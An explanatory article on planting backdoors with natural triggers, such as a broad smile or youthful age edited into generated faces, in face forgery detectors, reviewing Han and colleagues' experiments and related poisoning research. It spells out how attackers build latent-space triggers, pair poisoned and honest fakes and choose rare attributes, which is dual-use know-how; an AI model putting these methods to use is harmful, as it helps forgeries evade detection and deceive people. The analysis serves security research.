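# Backdoors with natural triggers in face generators and face forgery detectors

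## Backdoors, face generators and forgery detectors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. In the earliest experiments, the trigger was a bright pixel or a sticker. A natural trigger is an ordinary feature of the pictured face or scene, such as a broad smile, make-up or glasses. Researchers have planted backdoors with such triggers in face generators, which produce pictures of people, and in forgery detectors, which classify a face image as real or as generated or manipulated.

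### How a model produces a face

Most generators in this research are of two types. The older type is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). It consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator $D$ receives real photographs $x$ as well as pictures from $G$, and outputs an estimate of the probability that a picture is real. The two train in turn. On its turn, $D$ changes so as to raise the average of

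$$\log D(x) + \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr),$$

which is high when real photographs get a probability near one and generated pictures a probability near zero. On the other turn, $G$ changes so as to lower the second term, which means making pictures that $D$ mistakes for photographs. If all goes well, training ends with faces that $D$ cannot tell from real ones.

The list $z$ is the latent code. Changing its numbers changes the face, but at first nobody could say what each number did. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, whose latent code has 512 numbers, and explained part of the problem. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, every $z$ must still produce a plausible face, so the mapping from codes to faces bends around the gap, and a straight path through the codes no longer changes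 one attribute at a time. StyleGAN therefore passes $z$ through a small network that produces a second list of 512 numbers, $w$, and generates the picture from $w$. Because $w$ does not have to follow a fixed distribution, training can straighten out much of the bending. This makes editing directions practical. An editing direction is a vector that changes one attribute of the generated face, such as age, when added to the latent code.

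Diffusion models work differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a training image $x_0$ and mixed in random noise over 1,000 small steps until nothing else remained. After $t$ steps the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To produce a face, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Stable Diffusion, a well-known text-to-image model, does this in a compressed version of the image and steers every step with an encoding of the user's prompt. That encoding can play much the same part as StyleGAN's $w$, according to Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor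 Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*: add the right vector to it and the face smiles.

### How a detector judges one

A forgery detector is usually an ordinary image classifier with two classes. Cao and Gong (2021) used a typical set-up in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*. Software first crops the picture to the face. The classifier starts as Xception, a network already trained to sort general photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Gong replaced its last layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with a layer that had two, "real" and "fake", and continued training on several hundred thousand labelled faces. The resulting detectors classified 94% to 99% of test faces correctly.

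That accuracy was on fakes made with the same methods as the training fakes. When Cao and Gong tested detectors trained on one method against fakes made with another, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, barely better than chance, and in all but one pairing the detector caught fewer than one fake in ten. Each network had probably learned the traces of a single forging method rather than general signs of forgery. Training rewards any feature that separates images labelled real from images labelled fake, even if it has nothing to do with forgery, so an attacker who can add images to the training data can supply such a feature.

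### Poisoning a detector with a white square

Data poisoning means planting a backdoor by adding altered or mislabelled examples to the training data. The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it scores well on test images that the trainer has never seen. *BadNets* shows that poisoned training data are enough to teach a single ordinary network both to do its job and to change its output when the trigger appears. The attacker therefore doesn't need a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the first network's output, additions that the customer's fixed architecture would rule out.

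Gu and colleagues first used one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit as the trigger. The network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of the marked digits, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, a road-sign detector classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

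The same attack works on face forgery detectors. The attacker puts a white square in the corner of some fake faces, labels them "real" and gets them into the training set. The other fakes are labeled "fake", and only the square accounts for the difference, so the easiest way for the network to fit the data is to treat the square as proof of a real face. The trained detector then classifies any fake with the square as real.

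Han and colleagues ran this attack to compare it with their own. They trained their detector on 48,000 faces, half of them real. The poisoned images were StyleGAN faces with a white square of 20 by 20 pixels. They also added unmarked faces from the same generator, correctly labeled "fake". Without these, a detector tends to accept every face from the attacker's generator as real, with or without the square. That fault is cruder and easier to notice than the intended one.

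Three numbers describe such an experiment, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual formulas. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. In the white-square experiment it was 2.78%, or some 1,300 to 1,400 pictures. The attack success rate, ASR, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If $f$ is the model, $T$ the operation that applies the trigger and $y_{\text{target}}$ the chosen label, then

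$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\bigl[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\bigr].$$

For the white square it was 99.80%. Benign accuracy (BA) is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, $\Pr[f(x)=y]$, where $y$ is the correct label. BA was 99.98%, compared with 99.99% for an unattacked detector, so a customer who looked only at test accuracy would have seen no meaningful difference.

An earlier comparison by Cao and Gong shows how much the trigger contributes. They swapped the labels on about a quarter of the training faces, without any trigger, and the detector lost four percentage points of accuracy. They then put a chessboard covering 0.1% of the image on 5% of the faces and labelled those "real". The share of chessboard-marked fakes that the detector caught dropped from nearly all to none. Without a trigger, the mislabelled faces have nothing in common and the many correct labels outweigh them,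 whereas the chessboard gives them a shared feature that the detector can learn to associate with "real".

Both attacks rely on false labels, so someone who checks the data by hand might find a fake face marked "real". This risk explains the interest in clean-label attacks, which *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines as attacks that keep the original labels. Against a forgery detector, the attacker would put the square on genuine photographs, which are correctly labelled "real". But the network can classify those photographs by their other features, so training may give the square little weight. Attackers therefore disturb those features too. Abbasi and colleagues note that this takes more elaborate optimisation and typically requires either inside knowledge of the model or substitute data to practise on.

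None of these figures measures accidental activation, where an input triggers the backdoor without anyone intending it to. Gu and colleagues could rule this out for handwritten digits because they had checked that the corner was dark in every unmarked image, but no such check is possible for a smile, since people smile in ordinary photos.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Attackers can also fool a classifier without tampering with its training, by using adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the model misclassifies them. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe the difference between adversarial examples and backdoors geometrically. A trained model divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries between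 regions, whereas a backdoor attack moves those boundaries.

From this they conclude that patch backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial changes to the input, because a patch attacker has to interfere with both the training and the input, while an adversarial change gets the same result from an untouched model. That seems a little harsh. An adversarial change takes some computation against the target model or a good substitute for it, often afresh for each image, whereas the same white square works on any image.

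Bagdasaryan and colleagues' argument is stronger when the trigger is already part of the scene, because the attacker then doesn't need to modify the input. They imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to deface hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor would make every car that runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

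How far this applies to faces depends on the model. An attacker at a door with a face-recognition camera has no access to the digital image, so a trigger that someone can wear or act out is useful. A forger trying to get past a forgery detector already controls every pixel of the fake, so a smile is useful as a trigger mostly because it looks like part of the face and survives processing that would destroy a patch. Common defences tend to miss it for the same reasons.

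### Where triggers come from

Researchers classify triggers in several ways. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) separates artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner, from semantic ones, such as the green color of a car. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, separate digital triggers, which are edited into the picture, from physical ones, which were in front of the camera. These categories can overlap, since a Post-it on a stop sign is both physical and clearly artificial. Sorting triggers by origin avoids some of this overlap and gives roughly six groups.

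Patches completely cover a few pixels, while faint added patterns, such as a cartoon blended in at one-tenth strength, a wave of pale stripes or a slight warp, spread over the whole image. Some of these patterns are much easier to notice than others. When Han and colleagues showed poisoned faces to 22 people, the participants picked out every image with the blended cartoon but only about 7% of the warped ones.

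An attacker can use features already in photographs as triggers without editing the images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used training pictures of cars with racing stripes and cars painted green, and changed only their labels. Wenger and colleagues developed a method for finding such triggers by searching large public image collections for objects that often appear beside other objects. An attacker could, for example, relabel every table with a pencil on it as a chair, which would make the pencil a trigger. Worn objects, such as sunglasses and bandanas, are similar, but somebody has to put them on. This used to take a lot of work for faces, and researchers took more than 3,000 photographs for an earlier study of worn triggers.

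Attributes edited into a generated face are a newer kind of trigger. Han and colleagues add an editing direction for smiling to the latent code, so the face is generated with the trigger already in it. The style of the image or its scene can also be a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists among known triggers an Instagram filter that turns pictures grey, a sunrise tint, and an overlay that imitates a reflection in window glass.

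| Origin of the trigger | Example | Looks natural? | Occurs without the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | White square, chessboard | No | No |
| Faint added pattern | Blended cartoon, slight warp | Sometimes | No |
| Feature already in photographs | Racing stripes, pencil on a table | Yes | Yes |
| Worn object | Sunglasses, bandana | Yes | Yes, unless only the attacker owns one |
| Attribute edited into a generated face | Broad smile | Yes, if the edit is moderate | The smile does, the traces of editing do not |
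| Style or scene | Sunrise tint, filter, reflection | Mostly | Sometimes |

Authors use "natural" for either of the last two columns, so the term's boundaries are disputed. Whether a trigger looks natural determines if a person inspecting the data will notice it, while whether it occurs naturally determines if the attacker has to alter the input and how often strangers will set off the backdoor by accident.

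The term "natural trigger" is used loosely. Abbasi and colleagues apply it to the window reflection, while Han and colleagues class the same attack under invisible triggers and describe it only as "natural-looking". Abbasi and colleagues' survey lists eyeglass frames, which an early experiment used against face recognition, as both a patch and a semantic trigger. Semantic triggers also differ in whether anyone but the attacker might present them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow for a special hat that looks ordinary but that only the attacker has.

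*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) is a harder case. It uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in existing photographs and calls the result a natural trigger. The result looks natural, and people do wear sunglasses, but every poisoned picture has also been through the editing model, so the classifier may have learned the editor's traces along with the sunglasses, or instead of them. Testing the backdoor on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses would distinguish these possibilities. The same doubt applies to any smile generated from a latent code.

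The most workable rule is to call a trigger natural when it is an ordinary feature of the pictured face or scene, even if it was edited in. Smiles, make-up and glasses are natural triggers by this rule. A blended-in cartoon, a warp or an overlaid reflection is an added trigger, even if nobody notices it. Style is a borderline case because evening light belongs to the scene, while a filter laid over the finished picture is closer to an added pattern.

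### Two meanings of "natural backdoor"

The phrase "natural backdoor" causes more confusion than any of these boundaries because two groups of researchers use it for different things. Tao and colleagues use it for a weakness that a model can acquire from ordinary training on clean data, without any attack, so that some fixed change to its inputs reliably produces one particular wrong answer. They found that inserting the word "tomatoes" into film reviews flipped a normally trained model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in the same sense in *Securing Code Understanding*, for models that process computer code. They insist that "natural" means both that the triggers occur naturally and that the model learned its response to them from clean data during ordinary training.

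Other authors use "natural backdoor" for a backdoor that someone planted, with an everyday feature as its trigger. Han and colleagues use "natural backdoor attacks" in this sense, and Wenger and colleagues' "natural backdoor datasets" become poisoned only after relabelling. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses "natural" more loosely. There the attacker adds a natural sound artificially, mixing a fifth of a second of rain, thunder or birdsong into a one-second recording.

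From here on, "natural backdoor" has only Tao and colleagues' meaning, a trigger-like weakness in a model trained on clean data. A planted rule triggered by a smile is a backdoor with a natural trigger. Both can produce the same behavior. A detector that accepts smiling fakes as real may have learned from poisoned data, or from clean data in which real people happened to smile more than generated ones. Chen and colleagues found that bias in the training data was one cause of natural backdoors in code models.

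## Turning a facial attribute into a trigger for a forgery detector

A forger who uses a white square as a trigger has to put it on every fake, where anyone can see it. In experiments dated December 2023, Han and colleagues instead used a change to the face itself. They generated faces with StyleGAN, gave some of them an unusually broad smile or a certain skin texture, labelled those "real" and added them to a detector's training data. The trained detector accepted as real 97% to 99% of new fakes with the same feature, and it classified other faces almost as well as before.

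The attacker in these experiments doesn't know which network the detector uses and never sees its original training data, but can add images to that data with any label. Han and colleagues consider this realistic because developers need so many faces that they collect them from the internet or hand the training to an outside platform. The labels are harder to control, because the attack needs added images labelled "fake" as well as ones labelled "real". Uploading generated portraits to a photo-sharing site would at best plant a cruder backdoor, so in practice the attacker probably has to supply part of a labelled dataset.

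### Moving the trigger into the latent code

The trigger is a vector $t$ that the attacker adds to StyleGAN's latent code $w$. The generator $G$ then produces $G(w+t)$ instead of $G(w)$, which is roughly the same face with some feature changed, such as an added smile. The same vector changes different pixels in each image, because a smile on a narrow face turned to the left covers different pixels from a smile on a round face seen from the front.

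Attackers had used latent codes before, for a different purpose. In the method of *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the attacker finds the codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce two images from different classes, and generates a picture from a point between them:

$$x = G(\tau z_1 + (1-\tau) z_2).$$

The picture keeps the first image's label but has moved towards the second class. This is one way to disturb an image's ordinary features for a clean-label attack. The attacker still has to add the trigger separately.

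Kristanto, Wang and Rudolph (2022), in *Latent Space-Based Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, put the trigger in the latent space. According to Han and colleagues, the attacker in the Kristanto attack needed access to the target model and had to start from existing clean images, whereas the face attack needs only random codes. Kristanto and colleagues also admitted that the poisoned images barely resembled their original class. Han and colleagues suspect that the interpolation contributed to this, as did a generator in which changing one feature changed many others.

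### Letting a substitute detector find the trigger

One way to obtain $t$ is to search for the vector that best persuades a detector that generated faces are real. The attacker can't query the target for this, so Han and colleagues trained a substitute. They used ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, with 10,000 photographs and 10,000 StyleGAN faces. They then drew random codes in small batches, added the current $t$ to each, generated the faces and computed the substitute's cross-entropy loss,

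$$J(t) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p_{\text{sub}}\bigl(\text{real}\mid G(w_j+t)\bigr),$$

where $B$ is the number of faces in the batch and $p_{\text{sub}}$ is the probability that the substitute assigns to "real". The loss is small when the substitute accepts the faces. After each batch they moved $t$ a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest,

$$t \leftarrow t - \eta\,\nabla_t J(t),$$

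where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Since every batch contains new codes, the search can't settle on a vector that works for only one face.

Nothing so far limits the length of $t$, and a long vector distorts the face. The last operation therefore rescales it to a chosen length $\alpha$:

$$t \leftarrow \alpha\,\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert_2}.$$

On the finished faces the vector appears as rough skin, a feature nobody chose, and the roughness becomes more noticeable as $\alpha$ grows. Perhaps generated skin is smoother on average than photographed skin, so the detector treats roughness as evidence of a real face. Lengthening the vector also raised the ASR. With 4.17% of the training images poisoned, it was 93.0% at $\alpha = 1.0$ and 99.5% at $\alpha = 1.5$.

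This trigger is partly an adversarial example, because it is found by searching for faces that an unpoisoned substitute model already accepts. Some of its success might therefore come from fooling the target directly, without a backdoor. But ASR rose with the poisoning rate, so the poison accounted for at least part of that success.

Han and colleagues point out that the substitute's images didn't overlap with the target's training images and that the two networks had different architectures. Two other substitute architectures worked about as well, with ASRs of 97.7% and 96.8%. But the substitute's photographs came from FFHQ, a portrait collection that also supplied half the photographs in the target's dataset, and both sets contained StyleGAN fakes. The attacker in this version therefore knows more about the training data than "no access" suggests.

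### Choosing the attributes by hand

The custom trigger, as Han and colleagues call it, needs no substitute detector. The attacker picks some attributes and adds up their editing directions:

$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i\,a_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the editing direction for attribute $i$, scaled to length one, and $\beta_i$ is the strength of the edit. A negative $\beta_i$ reverses the attribute. The directions came from InterFaceGAN, an editing method that finds each direction by separating the latent codes of faces with the attribute from those of faces without it.

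Han and colleagues tried two such triggers. The first ($m=1$) used only the smile direction, with a positive $\beta_1$, to make the face smile more. The second ($m=2$) added the age direction, with a negative $\beta_2$, to make the face look younger as well. Unlike the rough skin, these are features that the attacker can name in advance and anyone would recognise in a photograph.

### Why the attacker also adds honest fakes

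As in the white-square experiment, the attacker also has to add faces without the trigger, correctly labeled "fake", or the detector tends to accept all the attacker's faces as real. This is a little surprising, since the clean training data already contained about 12,000 StyleGAN faces labeled "fake". Han and colleagues don't explain it, but the cause might be small differences in cropping or compression between the dataset's images and the attacker's.

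The attacker generates these extra faces from the same codes as the smiling ones, so the training data now contain pairs of the form

$$\bigl(G(w),\ \text{fake}\bigr),\qquad \bigl(G(w+t),\ \text{real}\bigr).$$

Both faces in a pair come from the same generator and have much the same features, pose and background. The attacker gives them different labels, which only the effect of $t$ can explain.

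Attacker benign accuracy, or ABA, measures whether this has worked. It is the share of untriggered faces from the attacker's generator that the detector still classifies as fake:

$$\text{ABA} = \Pr_w\bigl[f(G(w)) = \text{fake}\bigr].$$

Han and colleagues measured it on 1,000 new faces. Ordinary benign accuracy can't replace it, because its test set contains none of the attacker's images. A detector could score 99.9% on that set and still accept every face the attacker generates, whether or not the face is smiling.

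### Why rare attributes work best

Generators trained on ordinary photographs produce some smiling faces even without an edit. The clean data labels these faces "fake", which contradicts the poisoned examples. Han and colleagues therefore looked for attributes in the long tail of the data, meaning extreme values that few faces have.

Existing software could detect a smile but was poor at distinguishing a slight smile from a broad one. The researchers instead measured the mouth's share of the face's area, since a broader smile exposes more of the mouth. For most faces in the dataset, this share was between zero and 2.5%. The poisoned faces lay in the tail of this distribution, and a larger $\beta_1$ moved them further out. An age estimator also classed few of the dataset's faces as younger than 20.

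Combining rare attributes makes the overlap even smaller. If a share $P_s$ of faces have a broad smile, a share $P_y$ look young, and the two attributes are independent, the share with both is $P_s P_y$.

Suppose, to invent some percentages, that 4% of the 24,000 fakes in a training set smile as broadly as the poisoned faces and that 5% look as young. A trigger that consists of the smile alone then has 960 clean fakes against it. The attacker adds about 1,400 poisoned faces, so of all the generated faces with that smile, only 59% have the label "real". With the combined trigger, the expected number of clean fakes against it is

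$$24{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 = 48,$$

and the share labelled "real" rises to 97%. The damage to accuracy shrinks in proportion. A detector that treated every broad smile as proof of a real face would wrongly accept 4% of ordinary fakes, but if it required both attributes it would accept only 0.2%.

Smiling and age may well not be independent. If 10% of the young faces smiled that broadly, rather than 4%, 120 clean fakes would have both attributes, which is still far below 960. Adding an attribute can't increase the overlap, because a combination is never more common than its rarest part, but it would barely reduce the overlap if almost everyone with a broad smile were young.

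Only the smiling fakes weaken the poison. Photographs of real people with broad smiles are already labeled "real" and, if anything, help the attacker. Han and colleagues don't measure the two separately, so it is unclear how rare the attributes were among the fakes.

The paper's most direct evidence for combining attributes comes from a test with a weak smile ($\beta_1 = 1.5$) and a poisoning rate of 2.78%. The smile alone gave an attack success rate of 86.3%, and adding youth ($\beta_2 = -2.0$) raised it to 95.1%. The paper attributes the gain to the combination's smaller overlap with ordinary faces.

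There is another explanation, however. A second direction also makes the whole edit larger, and a larger edit is easier to learn whatever it depicts. If the two directions are at right angles, the length of $t$ grows from 1.5 to

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.0^2} = 2.5.$$

A smile of strength 2.5 with no change of age has the same length as the combination, and at the same poisoning rate its ASR was higher, at 97.7% compared with 95.1%. These figures are consistent with the general claim that rarity helps, since very broad smiles are also rarer than slight ones, but they don't show that two moderate attributes beat one extreme attribute. Testing that would require varying the attributes while keeping the length of $t$ fixed.

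Poisoning with rare inputs predates this attack. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) applies it to federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on data that stay on their own devices. The paper defines a $p$-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input $x$ satisfies $P_X(x) \le p$, where $P_X$ is the ordinary distribution of inputs and $p$ is small but above zero. The definition excludes $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur are easier to detect as outliers. Similarly, as an attacker adds unusual attributes to a face, the rule becomes easier to learn, but the face looks less like the rest of the data. A white square falls under the excluded case, because no clean face has one.

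Experiments on general image collections also support the argument. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, studied an attacker who can change labels but not images, and so must use a feature that some training images already have, such as a background colour. They trained a GAN to produce two versions of each class of image. The training objective favoured realistic versions that were easy to tell apart and differed in a way that had little to do with the class. Part of the GAN then scored the existing images, and the attacker relabelled those that showed the feature most clearly.

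On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class gave an ASR of 97.9%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Earlier attacks of this type often lost more than eight points of accuracy on average to exceed an ASR of 50%. Xu and colleagues' explanation for those losses is similar to the long-tail argument. Features common to the relabelled images also occur in ordinary test images, so the model misclassifies those test images too.

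### Results with StyleGAN faces

For the main experiments, Han and colleagues took 60,000 images from the Diverse Fake Face Dataset (DFFD). Half were photographs, 15,000 from FFHQ and 15,000 from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The other half were fakes, generated in equal numbers by StyleGAN and PGGAN, an earlier GAN. They trained the detector, a general-purpose image classifier named EfficientNet-B3, on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest. The poisoning rate was 2.78% for every attack. The optimised vector had length 1.3. The custom triggers had a smile strength of 2.5, and those that included age had an age strength of −2.0.

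| Trigger | BA (%) | ASR (%) | ABA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean detector) | 99.99 | – | 99.60 |
| Optimised vector (rough skin) | 99.99 | 97.10 | 99.20 |
| Broad smile | 99.91 | 97.70 | 99.40 |
| Broad smile and young age | 99.84 | 99.30 | 99.70 |
| White square | 99.98 | 99.80 | 100.00 |
| Blended cartoon | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Pale stripes | 99.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Hidden pattern fitted to each image | 99.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
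| Slight warp | 99.89 | 98.40 | 98.10 |

Most of the added triggers had a slightly higher ASR than the natural ones. Han and colleagues find this unsurprising, because with a natural trigger the detector has to learn a feature of the face rather than a pattern in the pixels, and they note that the gap can narrow at higher poisoning rates. The natural triggers, however, held up better against several common defences.

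Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. With 1,000 test faces, sampling error alone gives an ASR of about 97.5% a margin of roughly one percentage point either way, so the rough skin and the smile did equally well. The 99.3% for the combined trigger is probably a real improvement on both.

The clean detector misclassified about one of the 12,000 test images, and the detector with the combined trigger misclassified about 19. The custom triggers did not lower BA by more than 0.2 percentage points in any setting. According to the long-tail argument, the combined trigger should reduce accuracy less than the smile alone, but it reduced it slightly more. The difference is about eight images, and Han and colleagues give no figures for repeated training runs, so it is weak evidence either way.

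The attack also worked on other detectors, though at a higher poisoning rate of 4.17%. With ResNet-34, a larger relative of the substitute, ASR was 97.3% for the optimised vector, 99.2% for the smile and 99.3% for the smile with youth. With Xception, it was at least 97% for the optimised vector, 95.9% for the smile and 99.0% for the smile with youth. BA stayed above 99.6% throughout. All of these detectors are ordinary image classifiers, so the results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on detectors that identify forgeries in some other way.

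### The same attack with Stable Diffusion

With Stable Diffusion, Han and colleagues added the trigger to the encoding of the prompt, which takes the place of StyleGAN's $w$. They took a neutral prompt $p_0$, "a photo of person", and a second prompt $p_+$, "a photo of person, smile". If $E$ is the text encoder, the editing direction is the difference between the two encodings:

$$a = E(p_+) - E(p_0).$$

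Most of what the prompts have in common should cancel out, leaving the effect of the word "smile". To poison an image whose prompt is $p$, the attacker generates it from $E(p) + \beta a$ instead of $E(p)$.

Han and colleagues considered it impractical to optimise the trigger for a diffusion model because doing so took too much graphics memory. To find out how a change in $t$ would affect the finished picture, the attacker has to trace the calculation back through all the denoising steps.

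With the custom trigger, adding the smile vector at every denoising step could change the person as well as the expression. That would undermine the matching fakes, because the two faces in a pair would differ in far more than a smile. Han and colleagues therefore used the plain encoding from step $T$ down to step $0.7T$, by which point the rough structure of the picture is in place, and added the smile only from there to step zero.

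For two attributes, putting both words in the second prompt tended to cause other changes to the face, so they added the smile between steps $0.8T$ and $0.4T$ and then switched to the age vector for the remaining steps.

The fakes in this experiment's dataset were 10,000 faces each from PGGAN, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the poisoning rate was 3.99%. ASR was 96.5% for the smile and 96.6% for the smile with youth, compared with 100% for a white square and 97.1% for a slight warp. BA was above 99.8% for both natural triggers.

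The second attribute made almost no difference here, unlike in the StyleGAN results. Perhaps the age vector was applied too late to change the face much. ABA was also lower, at 97.4% for the smile and 98.4% for the combination. Han and colleagues do not report ABA for a clean detector on these images, so it is unclear whether the backdoor caused the extra errors or the faces were harder to classify.

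### How far the evidence reaches

All the fake faces in these experiments were generated from scratch. Forgers also put one person's face on another's body, edit photographs of real people, and transfer expressions from one video to another. Han and colleagues describe these methods but don't test them. The journal version appeared in 2025 with a narrower title, *Exploiting Backdoors of Face Synthesis Detection with Natural Triggers*, which fits the evidence better. Han and colleagues also didn't test blending-based detectors, which make their own fake training faces by blending real ones.

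The detection task was unusually easy, with a clean detector right 99.99% of the time. Cao and Gong's detectors did little better than chance on fakes from an unfamiliar source. *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025) reports the same drop in eight detectors, which scored at least 96% on FaceForensics++, a public collection of manipulated faces, but only 51% to 61% on another collection, Celeb-DF. ASR is hard to interpret when detectors perform this poorly. If half the fakes already pass as real, a trigger that gets nearly all of them through helps a forger much less than the ASR suggests. A fair measure would subtract the fakes that a clean detector accepts anyway.

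Han and colleagues avoided that difficulty by drawing their training and test images from the same sources. The triggered test faces also came from the same generator as the poisoned training faces, with the same vector added. A result by Xu and colleagues helps to show why this matters. Let $\delta$ be the share of images like the relabelled ones to which the trained model fails to give the target label. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between those images and the triggered test images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. Then

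$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon.$$

In the face experiments $\epsilon$ should be close to zero, because the attacker makes both sets of images in the same way. ASR then mostly measures how well the detector learned the poisoned data. If a forger produced the smile with another generator, or filmed a smiling actor, $\epsilon$ could be close to one and the bound would guarantee nothing, though the backdoor might still work. Nobody has shown that it does in those cases.

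As with the edited sunglasses, the detector may have learned traces of the edit rather than the feature itself. Han and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classification. It highlighted the mouth for the custom triggers and the whole face for the optimised vector. The mouth would be highlighted whether the detector had learned the smile or a flaw in how the generator draws an exaggerated mouth. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of the teeth in the Stable Diffusion images look abnormal, and a broad smile shows more teeth.

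There is some evidence that the detector learned the smile itself. When the edit was weak, both ASR and ABA were lower, which Han and colleagues attributed to ordinary smiling faces among the untriggered fakes. If so, the detector was confusing natural smiles with the trigger, so it must have learned something about smiles. But a weaker edit would also leave fainter traces, and that alone would make the matching fakes harder to separate from the poisoned faces.

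A better test would use fakes with broad smiles that weren't added by editing. If the detector accepted them, other people's fakes would get through by accident. If it rejected them, the attacker would have a natural-looking trigger that strangers can't set off, but the trigger would be more like a hidden pattern than a facial expression.

### Research since 2025

No independent replication of the smile attack seems to have appeared by December 2026. The newest generator in the experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4, came out in 2022, and there are no published results for the attack with current generators. Backdoor research on forgery detectors has focused mainly on hidden added patterns. Yuan and colleagues use an invisible pattern as their trigger. The most recent earlier backdoor attack on deepfake detectors they know of, *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024), also adds a pattern to the image.

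The latent-space method has developed further outside face detection. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an optimised trigger for Stable Diffusion, which Han and colleagues had considered impractical. The attack targets classifiers whose developers add generated images to their training data. The attacker inserts the trigger at an intermediate denoising step, which presumably leaves fewer steps to backpropagate through. The trigger is tuned against a substitute classifier whose weights stay fixed. This is a clean-label attack, but the substitute has the same architecture as the target, so the attacker has to know that architecture, which the smile attack doesn't require. The trigger is also meant to be invisible, which makes it an added trigger rather than a natural one.

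A face can itself be the trigger. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) concerns systems that decide whether a camera is pointed at a live person or a spoof, such as a printed photograph. The attacker chooses one face image, extracts its features and hides them in some of the live-face images in the training data. Those images look unchanged and keep their correct label. After training, the model accepts spoofs of the chosen face as live, while its accuracy on other inputs barely changes. The attacker doesn't have to edit the spoof to activate the backdoor, because the face it shows is the trigger.

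## Forgery detectors attacked with hidden added patterns

A forger can make an added pattern hard to see instead of replacing the white square with a smile. Attempts to do this have shown that blending-based detectors resist most added triggers, for a reason that probably applies to smiles too.

### The chessboard sticker

In 2021, Cao and Gong used a chessboard pattern as the trigger and did not try to hide it. It measured about nine by nine pixels and was placed in the bottom right corner of a face image 299 pixels wide. They poisoned 5% of the training set, about 47,000 images chosen at random from real faces and from fakes made with at least eight methods. The backdoor worked on fakes of every type.

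Cao and Gong tested the poisoned detector only on marked faces, so they didn't measure how the poisoning affected its accuracy on unmarked ones. They also added the sticker after software had cropped the faces. A working system crops the picture itself, so a forger would have to place the sticker inside the area that the system keeps.

### Detectors that make their own fakes

Blending-based detectors were a response to the poor performance of ordinary detectors on unfamiliar forgeries. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) starts from the observation that most face manipulation ends with the same operation, which is blending an altered face into an existing picture. The two sources differ slightly in sensor noise and compression, so the blend leaves a seam. A detector can learn to find seams without seeing any forger's work, because its developers can blend real photographs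 themselves:

$$b(x,x') = M\odot T(x') + (1-M)\odot x.$$

Here $x$ is the background photograph, $x'$ supplies the face, and $T$ is a set of small adjustments to that face. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the seam. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

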